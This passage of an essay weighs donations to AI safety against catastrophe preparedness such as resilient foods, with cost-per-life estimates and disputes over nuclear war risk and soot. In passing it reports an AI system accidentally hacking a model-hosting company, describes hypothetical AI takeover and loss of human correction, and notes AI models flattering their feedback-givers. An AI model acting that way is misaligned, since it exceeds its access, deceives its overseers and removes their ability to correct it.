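This reasoning applies to a field's total budget, and most donors control very little of that. Suppose the donor with 80% confidence in the AI-first view thinks a 75–25 split is right, but other people have already given $990 million to AI safety and $10 million to preparedness. By her own figures, the next dollar does about 34 times as much good in preparedness as in AI safety (2.8 ÷ 10 compared with 8.2 ÷ 990). She should give her whole $1 million to preparedness. If she divided it equally "to diversify", she would lose almost half of the good it could do.

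Larger donors might also adjust to her gift. Suppose a foundation wants preparedness to receive $10 million in total and supplies whatever other donors don't. If she gives $1 million, the foundation cuts its own grant by $1 million and moves the money to its next choice. If that is AI safety, her decision has no effect on the final split. She therefore has a reason to find out how the foundation will react, but still no reason to divide her own gift.

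Nobody adjusted in this way when SFF cut its grants to ALLFED, so a small gift probably added nearly its full value to the field. For two weeks in late 2025, it could have added twice its value, because donors offered to match gifts to ALLFED up to a total of $20,000 with money that would otherwise have gone to other causes, according to *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience*.

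A foundation with $100 million to spend is large enough relative to either field that it must consider how its own grants would change that field. The arguments for dividing the money between AI safety research and catastrophe preparedness are therefore much stronger for such a foundation than for a small donor.

### Disasters that AI causes or makes worse

Even donors who care only about risks from AI may have a reason to fund preparedness. Denkenberger argues that the next dollar for resilience can compete with the next dollar for AI safety even if AGI is near, because AI could cause the kinds of catastrophe ALLFED prepares for. It could worsen tensions between nuclear powers, speed up arms races and make miscalculation more likely. It could also help more people engineer a pandemic, and AI-enabled cyberattacks could shut down electricity and industry. In its November 2025 appeal, ALLFED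 adds engineered crop diseases to these risks and warns that militaries may already use AI in nuclear weapons systems and decisions.

This partly answers the claim that AGI will soon make food plans irrelevant. In the earlier example, a food programme loses three-quarters of its value if AGI arrives in five years instead of 20. If AI also raised the yearly chance of a nuclear war from 0.5% to 2% during those five years, the programme would keep all of its original value. Neither appeal estimates how much AI raises any of these chances, so they give a reason to increase the 0.5% figure but not to quadruple it.

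Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who has an AI capability becomes harder as it gets cheaper and more developers can produce it, so societies should also reduce the harm it does once it has spread. People can avoid some harmful uses, defend themselves against others, and repair the damage from attacks that succeed. Backup food, water and communications mostly help with repair, which doesn't require agreement about whether the attacker was a person or a machine.

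Events in 2026 have made cyberattacks the least speculative part of the argument. Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026) describes "a wave of seemingly AI-assisted cyberattacks" on water systems in the United States. It also mentions that OpenAI's systems had accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators may find that AI contributed little to the water attacks, and the utilities that OpenAI helped kept supplying water while they fixed the weaknesses. These incidents make a long regional outage easier to imagine, but they are much less severe than the global loss of industry in the 2021 model.

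The evidence on engineered diseases comes mostly from tests of AI systems' knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, runs such tests and also develops systems to detect outbreaks. Its *Building a three day early warning* reports that leading models now outscore every human expert the organisation has tested, each in the expert's own field. A high score does not mean that a novice with a chatbot could make and release a virus, since laboratory work needs materials and practical skill.

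### What "AI resilience" money buys

Funders have started to spend on this kind of protection, although little of it resembles ALLFED's work. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba writes that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for its AI resilience programme by about June 2026. He says the early OpenAI team believed a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, but that he and his colleagues now consider it only one part of the problem. The grants still cover alignment research, so some of this resilience money is funding AI safety.

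The programme's priorities in biology include protective equipment, indoor air cleaning, medical treatments and early detection of outbreaks. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the programme will cover natural diseases as well as those made with AI. SecureBio has received $17.2 million from the Foundation to expand its early-warning system. Better masks and air filters could keep power station operators and food workers on the job in an extreme pandemic, and Mulhall and colleagues wanted respirators for the same purpose. This is the closest the programme comes to preparing for a loss of industry.

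Zaremba wants to protect critical systems from cyberattacks, especially those of organisations that cannot afford strong defences. He does not mention food supply, or how people would get water if the defences failed. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation published a post on AI forecasting for smallholder farmers, but ordinary farm forecasts would be little help in a catastrophe that blocked sunlight.

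The programme could grow very large, since the Foundation has promised $25 billion in the coming years for AI resilience and medical research together, though it hasn't said how much each will get. According to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report based partly on The New York Times, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants across all its causes over eight months and paid out several hundred million of that.

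Separately, OpenAI, the company, is offering $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, with training and technical support (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). It hopes that organisations will use the full amount within six months, and operators of water systems and electricity grids will be among the first to get access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. A utility can use it to find and fix faults in its software, but not to buy a spare transformer or a backup radio.

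These offers mostly strengthen prevention and response. *Collective cyberdefense*, OpenAI's joint statement with other organisations, comes slightly closer to preparedness because it asks governments to coordinate recovery from attacks as well as defence. According to *New policy ideas for the intelligence age*, OpenAI has also offered $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for policy projects, some of them on making societies more resilient.

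Coefficient Giving funds protection against AI-enabled disease through its biosecurity programme. It expects to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026, according to its *Request for proposals*. It is particularly worried about viruses engineered with AI tools and about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* also lists a $30,000 grant from this programme to the company Synonym Bio for research on food production.

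Paying for defences might also make AI companies less careful. A company might release a dangerous model sooner if it thinks society can cope, or point to its foundation's grants when critics demand stronger safeguards. Critics have reason to watch for this because the Foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI. But early detection and better masks would remove only part of the danger from an engineered virus, so no company could reasonably treat them as a replacement for safeguards on its models.

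### Which AI disasters preparedness could soften

Preparedness would help most if AI damaged the systems that people depend on without trying to kill the survivors. If a cyberattack cut off electricity across a continent, hand pumps, stored designs for tools and a disconnected radio network would work as well as they would after a solar storm. If an AI error helped start a nuclear war, resilient foods would be as useful as after any other nuclear war. They might be even more useful against an engineered crop disease, because factories that make protein from gas need no crops and would probably still have power.

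No single set of preparations covers all of these. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which parts of the world are most resilient to global catastrophes, considers nuclear war, large cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses and pandemics, among others, and finds no place that is resilient to all of them. Self-sufficiency in food is among the factors that help most often. The study also finds that measures against one disaster can conflict with measures against another, and that even Australia, which is resilient to the widest range, would need trade and international cooperation.

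Food plans alone would save few people from infection in an engineered pandemic. They could still matter if the disease killed or frightened enough workers to stop deliveries, though contingency plans for those workers would matter more.

Food plans would help much less if AI went wrong slowly, with systems pursuing easily measured goals until people could no longer correct them. Food might still be plentiful in that case. A country that could run its water and food supply without computers could more easily switch off systems it no longer trusted, which might help if people noticed the problem in time. That benefit is speculative, and stockpiling food would not help people recognize when to switch the systems off.

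The hardest case for preparedness is a hostile AGI that has already taken control, which is also the scenario that worries many AI safety donors most. It could cut off supplies or attack refuges, and if nobody could shut it down, more food would only postpone the outcome. Preparedness might buy time during a failed or partial takeover, for example if an AI system attacked the grid but people could still shut it down.

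The value of preparedness as protection from AI therefore depends on how much of the AI risk comes through disasters that survivors could recover from. Suppose the total risk is 10%, a tenth of it comes from blackouts, wars and pandemics that AI helps to cause, and a $100 million programme averts a tenth of that part. Then the gain is

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001

or ten basis points, as much as the food programme in the first invented example gained from nuclear war. If only a hundredth of the AI risk comes from such disasters, the gain is one basis point. A donor also cannot simply add either figure to the value she has already calculated for nuclear war. If her 0.5% yearly chance of war includes wars that AI helps to start, she would be counting the same lives and the same lost future twice.

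## The case for judging preparedness by lives saved this century

The models in the previous sections measure harm as a share of humanity's long-term potential. Some donors doubt that anyone can estimate this, or do not want to base their giving on the interests of people thousands of years from now. They judge a donation by how many people it would save now or in the next few decades. By that measure, the value of preparedness no longer depends on whether survivors would rebuild, but preparedness has to compete with ordinary health charities as well as AI safety.

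### Reasons to discount the far future

Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean our inability to foresee most consequences of an act. A donor can make a reasonable guess about what emergency food would do in the year after a war, but not about what the survivors' descendants would do. If good and bad surprises were equally likely, they would cancel out and she could ignore them. Her choice is harder when she sees reasons on both sides and cannot weigh them. For example, food plans might keep a democracy going after a war, or save a dictatorship that later gains control of AGI.

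Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge cluelessness in their paper on resilient foods but do not model it. Janzwood, one of the paper's reviewers, largely agreed that they could do nothing about it in their analysis.

Counting only near-term lives does not fully solve the problem, because people saved from a famine also change the future in unpredictable ways, and ignoring those effects does not make them zero. Even some near-term effects are disputed. A commenter on Denkenberger's 2025 appeal thought ALLFED saved human lives about as cheaply as the best health charities, but did not know whether saving human lives was good or bad once the effects on animals were included.

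Discounting is a more familiar objection. Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At 3% a year, a benefit 100 years away counts for about 5% of the same benefit today. Denkenberger and colleagues used a rate of zero for both costs and benefits. Bates (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*, replied that refusing to value a life less because it comes later determines only one part of the discount rate. He thought most economics editors would automatically reject a paper that projected benefits so far ahead without testing other rates. Denkenberger and colleagues called this an important point for future work.

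Discounting alone would probably not put AI safety ahead, though Bates is right that they should have tested other discount rates. At 3%, the resilient food programme would lose about a quarter of its value in the S model and about 60% in the E model, where it has to stay useful for 75 years. Even if discounting took nothing from AI safety, the 100 millionth dollar would do more good in resilient foods in both models. Discounting matters more in a comparison with health charities, which save people soon. At 1% a year, an endless future as good as the present is worth only as much as 100 undiscounted years.

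The philosopher David Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion without discounting. Suppose each century is worth v if people survive it, and the chance of extinction is r in every century. Surviving this century is then worth

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v ÷ r

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the gain is

f × r × v ÷ r = f × v

Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only as much as one century, because another disaster would probably follow later. This value doesn't depend on r, the level of risk, so safety work isn't worth more when the risk is higher, though the people most pessimistic about risk might expect it to be.

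The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", and that the risk will fall sharply if people get through it. AI-first donors have a reason to expect this if they think a safe AGI would remove most other risks. Surviving this century is worth about six centuries if the risk stays at 16% per century, but 10,000 centuries if it drops to 0.01% per century afterwards. But this reply relies on a forecast about the distant future, which a donor worried about cluelessness does not trust.

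When both fields are measured by long-term potential, Thorstad's argument reduces their value by the same factor, so it favours neither. But it makes deaths in a disaster more important relative to permanent damage. The earlier models give no value to preventing a famine that kills billions if humanity later recovers completely.

### What changes when a donor counts lives

Suppose the nuclear war in the first section's invented example would kill five billion people. The $100 million food programme then saves

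0.005 × 20 × 5 billion × 0.10 = 50 million lives

in expectation, at $2 each. If an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the $1 billion AI programme saves eight million lives at $125 each. On average, a dollar now does about 60 times as much good in preparedness, compared with ten times when the donor counted long-term potential.

Judging by lives saved this century strengthens the case for preparedness, because a war that kills most people then counts as more than half as bad as extinction. Someone as confident as Bostrom that civilization would recover could reject the long-term case for food preparedness and still accept this one. This case depends on the death toll, though, and published estimates for smaller disasters vary widely.

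### Estimates of the cost per life

Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce made an early estimate in 2016 for disasters that cut world harvests by about 10%. They put the yearly chance at 0.3% to 3%. Some 400 million people would die in the middle case, because grain prices would roughly triple and hundreds of millions were already malnourished. An international plan would cost $1 million to $30 million, stay useful for 3 to 30 years, and raise the chance that emergency food worked from below 1% to between 1% and 10%. With middle values, the plan saves about

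0.0095 × 9.5 × 400 million × 0.028 ÷ $5.5 million ≈ 0.18 lives per dollar

or one life for roughly $5. Denkenberger has given an overall range of $0.20 to $400 per life for food work. The chances of success are the pair's own guesses, and a death toll of 400 million assumes that the world would respond badly to a shortage it could largely cover by feeding less grain to animals.

Denkenberger and colleagues also concluded in 2022 that AI safety generally saves people now alive at low cost. The mean inputs of their model give

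1.7 × 10⁻¹² × 8 billion ≈ 0.014 lives per dollar

or about $75 per life, if an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. For comparison, GiveWell, which recommends health charities in poor countries, puts the cost of saving a life through those charities at around $5,000.

The most detailed near-term estimate for preparedness comes from *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*, by the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which looks for causes that do a lot of good per dollar. CEARCH estimates that a $1 million campaign to persuade governments to prepare for a food crisis would avert 6,000 deaths, at about $170 each. When it also counts illness and economic damage, it estimates that the campaign would do about 30 times as much good per dollar as a typical GiveWell-recommended charity.

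CEARCH puts the yearly chance of at least 1°C of cooling over land at about 1 in 400. Most of that risk comes from large volcanic eruptions, although a nuclear war would probably do more damage. The calculation uses DALYs (disability-adjusted life years), each of which is a year of healthy life lost. Cooling disasters cost an expected 11.3 million DALYs a year. A policy breakthrough would prevent 0.35% of that loss, and the benefit would add up to about 25 years at today's level. The campaign has a 24% chance of success, so it saves

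11.3 million × 25 × 0.0035 × 0.24 ≈ 240,000 DALYs

The estimated chance of success comes mostly from a survey that asked seven experts about two people working for five years to change policy in one country. Only two of the experts worked on food resilience, and they were slightly more optimistic than the whole group.

CEARCH argues for a different kind of preparedness from ALLFED's early work. Most of the expected harm comes from cooling of 1–4°C, when governments could prevent famine by keeping trade open, wasting less food and giving animal feed to people. New foods account for less than 1% of the deaths that a breakthrough would avert. ALLFED replied that even a 1% fall in food output raises prices by about 7%, so new foods could help in smaller crises too. It also counts moving crops to more suitable areas as a resilient food, and argues that policy work needs research behind it. CEARCH's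 author agreed about the research but still thought the next dollar should go to advocacy.

### Why another estimate is 4 instead of 30

The commenter on Denkenberger's appeal had also reviewed CEARCH's work, and put the same advocacy at 4.08 times as good as GiveWell's top charities. Three adjustments to CEARCH's unrounded figure of 32.9 produce this result:

32.9 × 0.505 × 0.736 × ⅓ ≈ 4.08

The first factor, 0.505, reflects fewer deaths in mild cooling than CEARCH assumed. The main evidence is the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815, which cooled farmland by about 1°C. The reviewer extended CEARCH's assumptions to that year and got 27 million deaths worldwide. Historians have found records of about 65,000 deaths in Europe, some of them due to other causes, and most estimates for Indonesia are below 100,000. Even after a large allowance for unrecorded deaths, the reviewer estimated that only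 0.2% of Europe's population died.

CEARCH's author answered that nobody was counting deaths around the world when Tambora erupted in 1815, so a famine that killed 1% of humanity could have gone unnoticed. Few people depended on imported food then, but export bans today could cause famine in countries that rely on imports. The model gives mild cooling an 80% chance of killing nobody, an 18% chance that trade stops and 3% of people die, and a 2% chance that countries also fail to adapt and 6% die. Tambora is good evidence that 1°C of cooling need not kill tens of millions, though not of what would happen if trade broke down.

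The factor of 0.736 reflects the reviewer's expectation that vulnerability to famine will fall faster than CEARCH estimated, which would leave less famine for the policy to prevent. CEARCH expected a fall of 1.8% a year, based on trends in poverty, hunger and grain production. The reviewer preferred trends in poverty and malnutrition, which gave 2.9%. CEARCH's author objected that richer countries may depend even more on trade.

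The final third is a guess. CEARCH's estimate had already fallen by about 90% during the review, and the reviewer expected it to fall further, partly because experts tend to overrate work in their own field. This guess accounts for about half the gap. Without it, the advocacy would be about 12 times as good as GiveWell's charities.

ALLFED also disputes CEARCH's balance between volcanic and nuclear risk, and accepting its view would move the estimate the other way. ALLFED thinks CEARCH underestimates both the probability of nuclear war and the smoke it would produce. In one rerun with more smoke, the 75th-percentile cooling rose from 0.66°C to 3°C, so more pessimistic assumptions about war could considerably raise the value of advocacy. The number of healthy years saved per death averted does not explain the gap either, but it matters a great deal in the comparison with AI safety.

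### The exchange over the Impact List

In 2026 the website Impact List began ranking wealthy philanthropists by the good their donations do. *Introducing Impact List* explains that the site counts effects over the next 100 years by default, though users can change the horizon and the discount rate. The site had classed ALLFED as disaster relief. Denkenberger argued that ALLFED belonged closer to AI safety, partly because the site's figure of $137 per life for AI safety was close to the $170 implied by CEARCH.

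The two figures do not use the same unit. The site counts 80 healthy years as one life. It estimates that $1.2 million of AI safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. With eight billion people over a century, that saves

8 billion × 100 ÷ 1 million = 800,000 healthy years

or 10,000 lives at $120 each, close to the published $137. But CEARCH's campaign saves only about 40 healthy years for each death it averts. If 80 years made a life there too, the cost would be about $330 instead of $170.

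Denkenberger objected to the 80 years, which he thought unrealistic without radical life extension, and pointed out that GiveWell counts roughly 30 to 37 years per death averted. That makes sense for a famine, where most victims have already lived part of their lives. Extinction would also prevent all births later in the century, so the site's estimate for AI safety includes those people's years too. If a donor counts only people now alive, and they have about 40 healthy years left on average, AI safety saves 0.27 healthy years per dollar, slightly more than the 0.24 saved by CEARCH's campaign.

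The site's author agreed that ALLFED needed its own estimate and asked two AI models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable, to make one with little guidance. They started from CEARCH's figure but estimated that ALLFED was less cost-effective, partly because its other work had not been evaluated as thoroughly as policy advocacy. In *Introducing Impact List*, Denkenberger replies that ALLFED's pandemic work may be even more cost-effective. He adds that the models later lowered their long-term estimate for the opposite reason, that the food pilots had been evaluated but the policy work had not. He thinks it is more defensible to assume that ALLFED's projects are similarly cost-effective.

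He conceded that outside evaluations had put ALLFED and AI safety closer together than his own papers had. The site's author warned that a fully automatic version would be easy to exploit because AI models tend to agree with the people who give them feedback. The models' estimates are therefore weak evidence for either side.

### AI safety as a near-term cause

The table compares the estimates in healthy years, using the site's figure for AI safety and an assumed 40 healthy years per life for Denkenberger and Pearce's plan. A number above 1 means a dollar does more good in AI safety.

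| Preparedness estimate | Healthy years per dollar | AI safety's advantage, everyone this century | AI safety's advantage, people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denkenberger and Pearce's food plan | 7 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| CEARCH's advocacy campaign | 0.24 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| The reviewer's version of that campaign | 0.03 | 19 | 9 |
| A gift to ALLFED, same reviewer | 0.007 | 80 | 36 |

Counting only lives saved this century can put either field ahead. Preparedness wins easily under the 2016 assumptions about famine deaths but loses under the reviewer's. The AI figure is no more certain than the others. If reducing AI risk cost ten times as much as the site assumes, CEARCH's campaign would be the better buy in both columns.

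Short AI timelines make AI safety more attractive to these donors. An AI catastrophe in 2031 would kill almost everyone alive today, while one in 2100 would mostly kill people not yet born. At a 3% discount rate, a life lost in five years counts for 86% of a life lost now, and a life lost in 60 years counts for 17%. A reader of the Impact List suggested leaving AI risk out of the default ranking because most people would expect the ranking to count lives already saved. The list's author replied that, over a 100-year horizon, the disagreement is mostly about how the world works rather than about values.

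If an early AGI shortened the benefit of CEARCH's campaign from 25 years to five, the campaign would save about 0.05 healthy years per dollar, and AI safety's advantage in the first column would grow from 2.4 times to 12 times. Denkenberger accepts that short AGI timelines leave fewer years in which preparedness matters, but thinks the yearly risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics have risen since 2021.

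All of this assumes that an AI catastrophe kills people. In the slower kind of failure, people might stay healthy, and a donor who counts only healthy years this century would have little reason to pay to prevent it.

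## How likely nuclear war is and what it would destroy

The case for emergency food depends on how likely a nuclear war is, how much famine it would cause, and how much of humanity's future it would permanently destroy. A tenfold error in any of these estimates can make the work look up to ten times better or worse than it is. The first estimate can draw on about eighty years of history and the second on climate models, but there is almost no evidence for the third.

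### From false alarms to a yearly probability

In the S model of resilient foods, the yearly chance of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia is about 0.6%. Denkenberger and colleagues started from a 2013 study of inadvertent war by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler. In an inadvertent war, one side launches because it wrongly believes the other has attacked. The study used a fault tree, a diagram of everything that has to go wrong, with a probability at each step.

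In the American warning system, a suspicious signal leads to a missile display conference. If the officers cannot dismiss the signal, they hold a threat assessment conference, and after that a missile attack conference. From 1977 to 1983, there were between 43 and 255 missile display conferences each year, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. For a war to start by mistake, a false alarm has to pass every stage and a leader then has to order a launch. The study's estimates of the yearly chance of this range from 0.02% to 7%.

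Denkenberger and colleagues turned that range into a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability with two numbers, a and b. Its mean is a ÷ (a + b). Loosely, a counts wars and b counts quiet years, so every further year without a war adds one to b. The distribution that fits the range has a = 0.61 and b = 30.19:

0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 30.19) ≈ 2.0% a year

The American procedures had been in place since about 1975, so by 2022 they had gone 47 years without causing a war. Adding 47 to b gives

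0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 77.19) ≈ 0.8% a year

The model then assumes another 49 years without nuclear war. At the end of that period the mean would be about 0.5%. The model uses the average over the whole period, which is 0.6%.

The result could be too low. If the 2013 study already took account of the fact that no false alarm had led to war, the update uses the same evidence twice and lowers the figure too far. The calculation also leaves out deliberate attacks, and including them would raise the figure.

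The absence of nuclear war since 1945 also does little to show which of the lower estimates of annual risk is right. If the chance of nuclear war were 5% a year, the world would have had only a 2% chance of avoiding it from 1945 to 2022, so the record is good evidence against rates that high. The chance of avoiding it would have been 46% at 1% a year and 96% at 0.05% a year, so the record is consistent with both rates, although the first is twenty times the second.

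The E model starts from a distribution with a = 1 and b = 142, for a mean of 0.7%. According to the paper, this figure follows from 77 quiet years and a "maximum entropy" prior, meaning a starting point that assumes as little as possible. The usual choice would be a uniform prior, with a and b both equal to 1, but that gives

1 ÷ (1 + 78) ≈ 1.3% a year

The world would have needed another 64 quiet years to reach 142. The paper's appendix derives only the S model's figure, so the source of the 142 is unclear. The discrepancy matters little for funding. A uniform prior would raise the yearly chance, averaged over the E model's 149 years, from 0.5% to 0.7%, which would make preparedness look somewhat better.

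### What experts and forecasters expect

Forecasters who consider politics as well as the years without nuclear war mostly give lower probabilities. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of the American public answered 10%.

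The table converts these answers to yearly chances. It also adds estimates from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

| Source | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| S model | Inadvertent full-scale US–Russia war | 0.6% |
| E model | Full-scale US–Russia war | 0.5% |
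| 2022 tournament, experts | A tenth of humanity killed | 0.12% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | A tenth of humanity killed | 0.06% |
| 2024 survey, experts | Ten million people killed | 0.25% |
| 2024 survey, superforecasters | Ten million people killed | 0.05% |

Even the experts of 2024 gave less than half the S model's probability, although they were forecasting a much broader event, since a war between India and Pakistan could also kill ten million people. They thought Russia and NATO were the pair most likely to cause such a catastrophe, but spread the risk fairly evenly over five pairs of rivals. If Russia and NATO account for a quarter of the risk, the yearly chance of a catastrophe between them is about 0.06%, a tenth of the S model's figure. The same calculation for the superforecasters gives a little over 0.01%.

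Using the experts' 0.06% would lower the E model's estimate for the next dollar spent on food work from 100 times as good as AI safety to about 13 times, and for the 100 millionth dollar from 4 times as good to about half as good. The S model's results would fall by only about a third, because most of the value it estimates comes from smaller harvest failures, which also have other causes. A donor who trusts the experts can therefore still favour food work over AI safety for the first few million dollars under either model, but for the full $100 million only under the S model.

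There are two reasons to be cautious about these forecasts. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for forecasters' skill comes from questions about the next one to six months. The superforecasters' answers are also hard to reconcile. Those in the 2022 tournament put the yearly chance of a tenth of humanity dying, about 800 million people, slightly higher than those in the 2024 survey put the chance of ten million dying. The panels were different, but 800 million deaths should be much less likely than ten million.

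Experts have sometimes given much higher estimates. In 2005 the Lugar Survey polled 79 specialists in non-proliferation and national security, whose median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but this is only weak evidence for the lower estimates, because a 20% forecast also implies that an attack is unlikely.

A later article on the same 2024 survey, which the Belfer Center at Harvard has presented, still gives an expert median of 5%. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that asked forecasters and experts separately about the first use of a nuclear weapon and about escalation afterwards. Separating the two questions would help with the food models, since one weapon used on a battlefield would not cause a nuclear winter.

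### Ukraine, arms control and AI

A model that only counts years without nuclear war treats 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, as one more such year and lowers its estimate of the risk. In the 2024 survey, by contrast, the median expert thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, but gave such a conflict only a 5% chance by 2030. Futures with such a conflict therefore account for about 15% of the total risk (0.05 × 3).

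A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would double the risk, and experts gave an invasion a 25% chance by 2030. On those figures, about half of the risk is in scenarios where China invades. Both food models leave out China, so they may miss one of the main ways a very large nuclear war could start.

Arms control has weakened over the same period. *Extinction of the human species* lists the non-renewal of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, among the reasons for concern. The world still has about 12,500 warheads, roughly nine-tenths of them American or Russian, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, adds that essentially every nuclear-armed state is now modernising or expanding its arsenal. A new American missile is due to stay in service until about 2075. With smaller arsenals, a war today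 would probably do less damage than one in 1985, but these trends give little reason to accept both food models' assumption that the yearly risk will keep falling.

AI could raise the risk of nuclear war by giving leaders bad advice in a crisis, or lower it by helping them recognise a false alarm. In their reply to reviewers, Denkenberger and colleagues accepted that AI in nuclear command systems might change the probability of war, but they left this out because modelling it properly would have needed a long section of its own.

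The 2024 survey comes closest to giving a number. One of its six general policies would have the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agree on how to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and suspend the use of high-risk systems there. The median expert thought that all six policies together would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, so this one alone is unlikely to cut it by more than half. The participants' two favourites were a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis and "failsafe reviews", in which each state checks its own forces for ways a weapon could be used by mistake. The experts expected these to cut the risk by 25% and 20% respectively.

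That survey closed in August 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. The policy also covers only AI inside command systems, so it would do nothing about the faster arms races that Denkenberger fears, or about a cyberattack that disabled a country's early-warning radars.

### Soot, cooling and famine

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across a wide area. If there is enough to burn and the wind is light, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and drives a column of smoke upwards. Rain soon washes out the smoke that stays in the lower atmosphere, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. Sunlight heats the black soot, which makes it rise further, and the ground below gets colder, darker and drier.

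In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) used models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how soot from a nuclear war would lead to hunger. They modelled six wars that would put between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the worst, between the United States and Russia, the calories harvested would fall by about 90% after three to four years, according to CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*.

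| War | Soot | Deaths from famine |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | about 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, larger weapons | 37 million tonnes | about 2 billion |
| United States–Russia | 150 million tonnes | over 5 billion |

The soot figures are inputs to the climate model, and weapons scientists dispute them. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) simulated the smallest of these wars in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. They ran the simulation at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and modelled the fireball, the fire and the rising smoke in detail. About 0.2 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, a twenty-fifth of the amount in the table, and the effect on the climate was small. If that result is right, the war would still kill tens of millions of people in the cities but cause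 little or no global famine.

*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to how much soot the fires would release and what kind of fire would follow an attack on a dense city. Alan Robock, a co-author of the famine study, and his colleagues objected that Los Alamos had:

- simulated an area with too little to burn, more like a suburb than a city centre
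- assumed too much wind for a firestorm to form
- left out the heat that clouds release as they condense, which would lift the smoke higher
- stopped the simulation too early, after 40 minutes

In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos group reported further simulations with a range of fuel loads. It said that its wind of 2.4 metres per second was slow enough for a firestorm, but agreed that accounting for the heat from clouds would take more work. This omission matters because the heat would push soot upwards, and the two groups disagree about how high the soot would rise.

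A third group, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, published *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* in 2020. According to a comment on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, Livermore did not estimate how likely firestorms are, but found that soot could well rise high if they formed. Los Alamos, according to the same comment, simulated only small fission weapons. American and Russian warheads are many times more powerful and would burn much larger areas, so the Los Alamos result cannot simply be applied to a war between the two countries, the most important case in the food models.

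If a donor carries it over anyway, 150 million tonnes becomes 6 million, a twenty-fifth as much. That is close to the smallest war in the table, and the death toll from famine would be about 300 million instead of 5 billion. The war would then resemble one of the smaller harvest failures in the food models. In the S model, the expected lasting harm from those failures is large, so food work would keep about three-quarters of its value. The E model puts that harm at almost none, and the next dollar spent on food work would fall from 100 times as good as one spent on AI safety to about twice as good.

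If she gave each group's view a 50% chance, the expected value of food work in the E model would fall by only about half, because almost all of it comes from the severe case. To overturn the result on this ground alone, she would have to be nearly certain that Los Alamos was right and that its finding also applied to large weapons.

Congress asked the US National Academies to review the evidence. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), contains no new modelling or estimate of deaths. The committee found the largest uncertainties in how cities would burn and how societies would respond. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The worst case in Xia and colleagues' study uses 4,400. The committee also thought a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than to use all of it, which some earlier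 studies had assumed. Both points suggest somewhat less soot than in that worst case, but harvest losses may not shrink in proportion, because the first few tens of millions of tonnes of soot already block much of the sunlight.

Ross thinks institutional interests help explain the split. University scientists tend to find that nuclear war would cause severe cooling, which weakens the case for ever striking first, while scientists at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt that finding. He also criticises the laboratories for working apart from the university groups. He clearly sympathises with the universities, and we can't tell from either side's motives which one models the fires more realistically. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

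Famine deaths also depend on how people respond. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* notes that Xia and colleagues assumed a complete end to the food trade and only limited adaptation. Other models, which assume continued trade and fast, large-scale adaptation, suggest that many or even all of the famine deaths could be avoided. The case for preparedness depends on this result, since it shows that there are lives to save. But a donor's money would add little if governments would adapt without any preparation, and none of these models can predict whether they would. Harvests could also fall by more than the cold alone would cause, because bombed countries would stop making fertiliser and pesticides.

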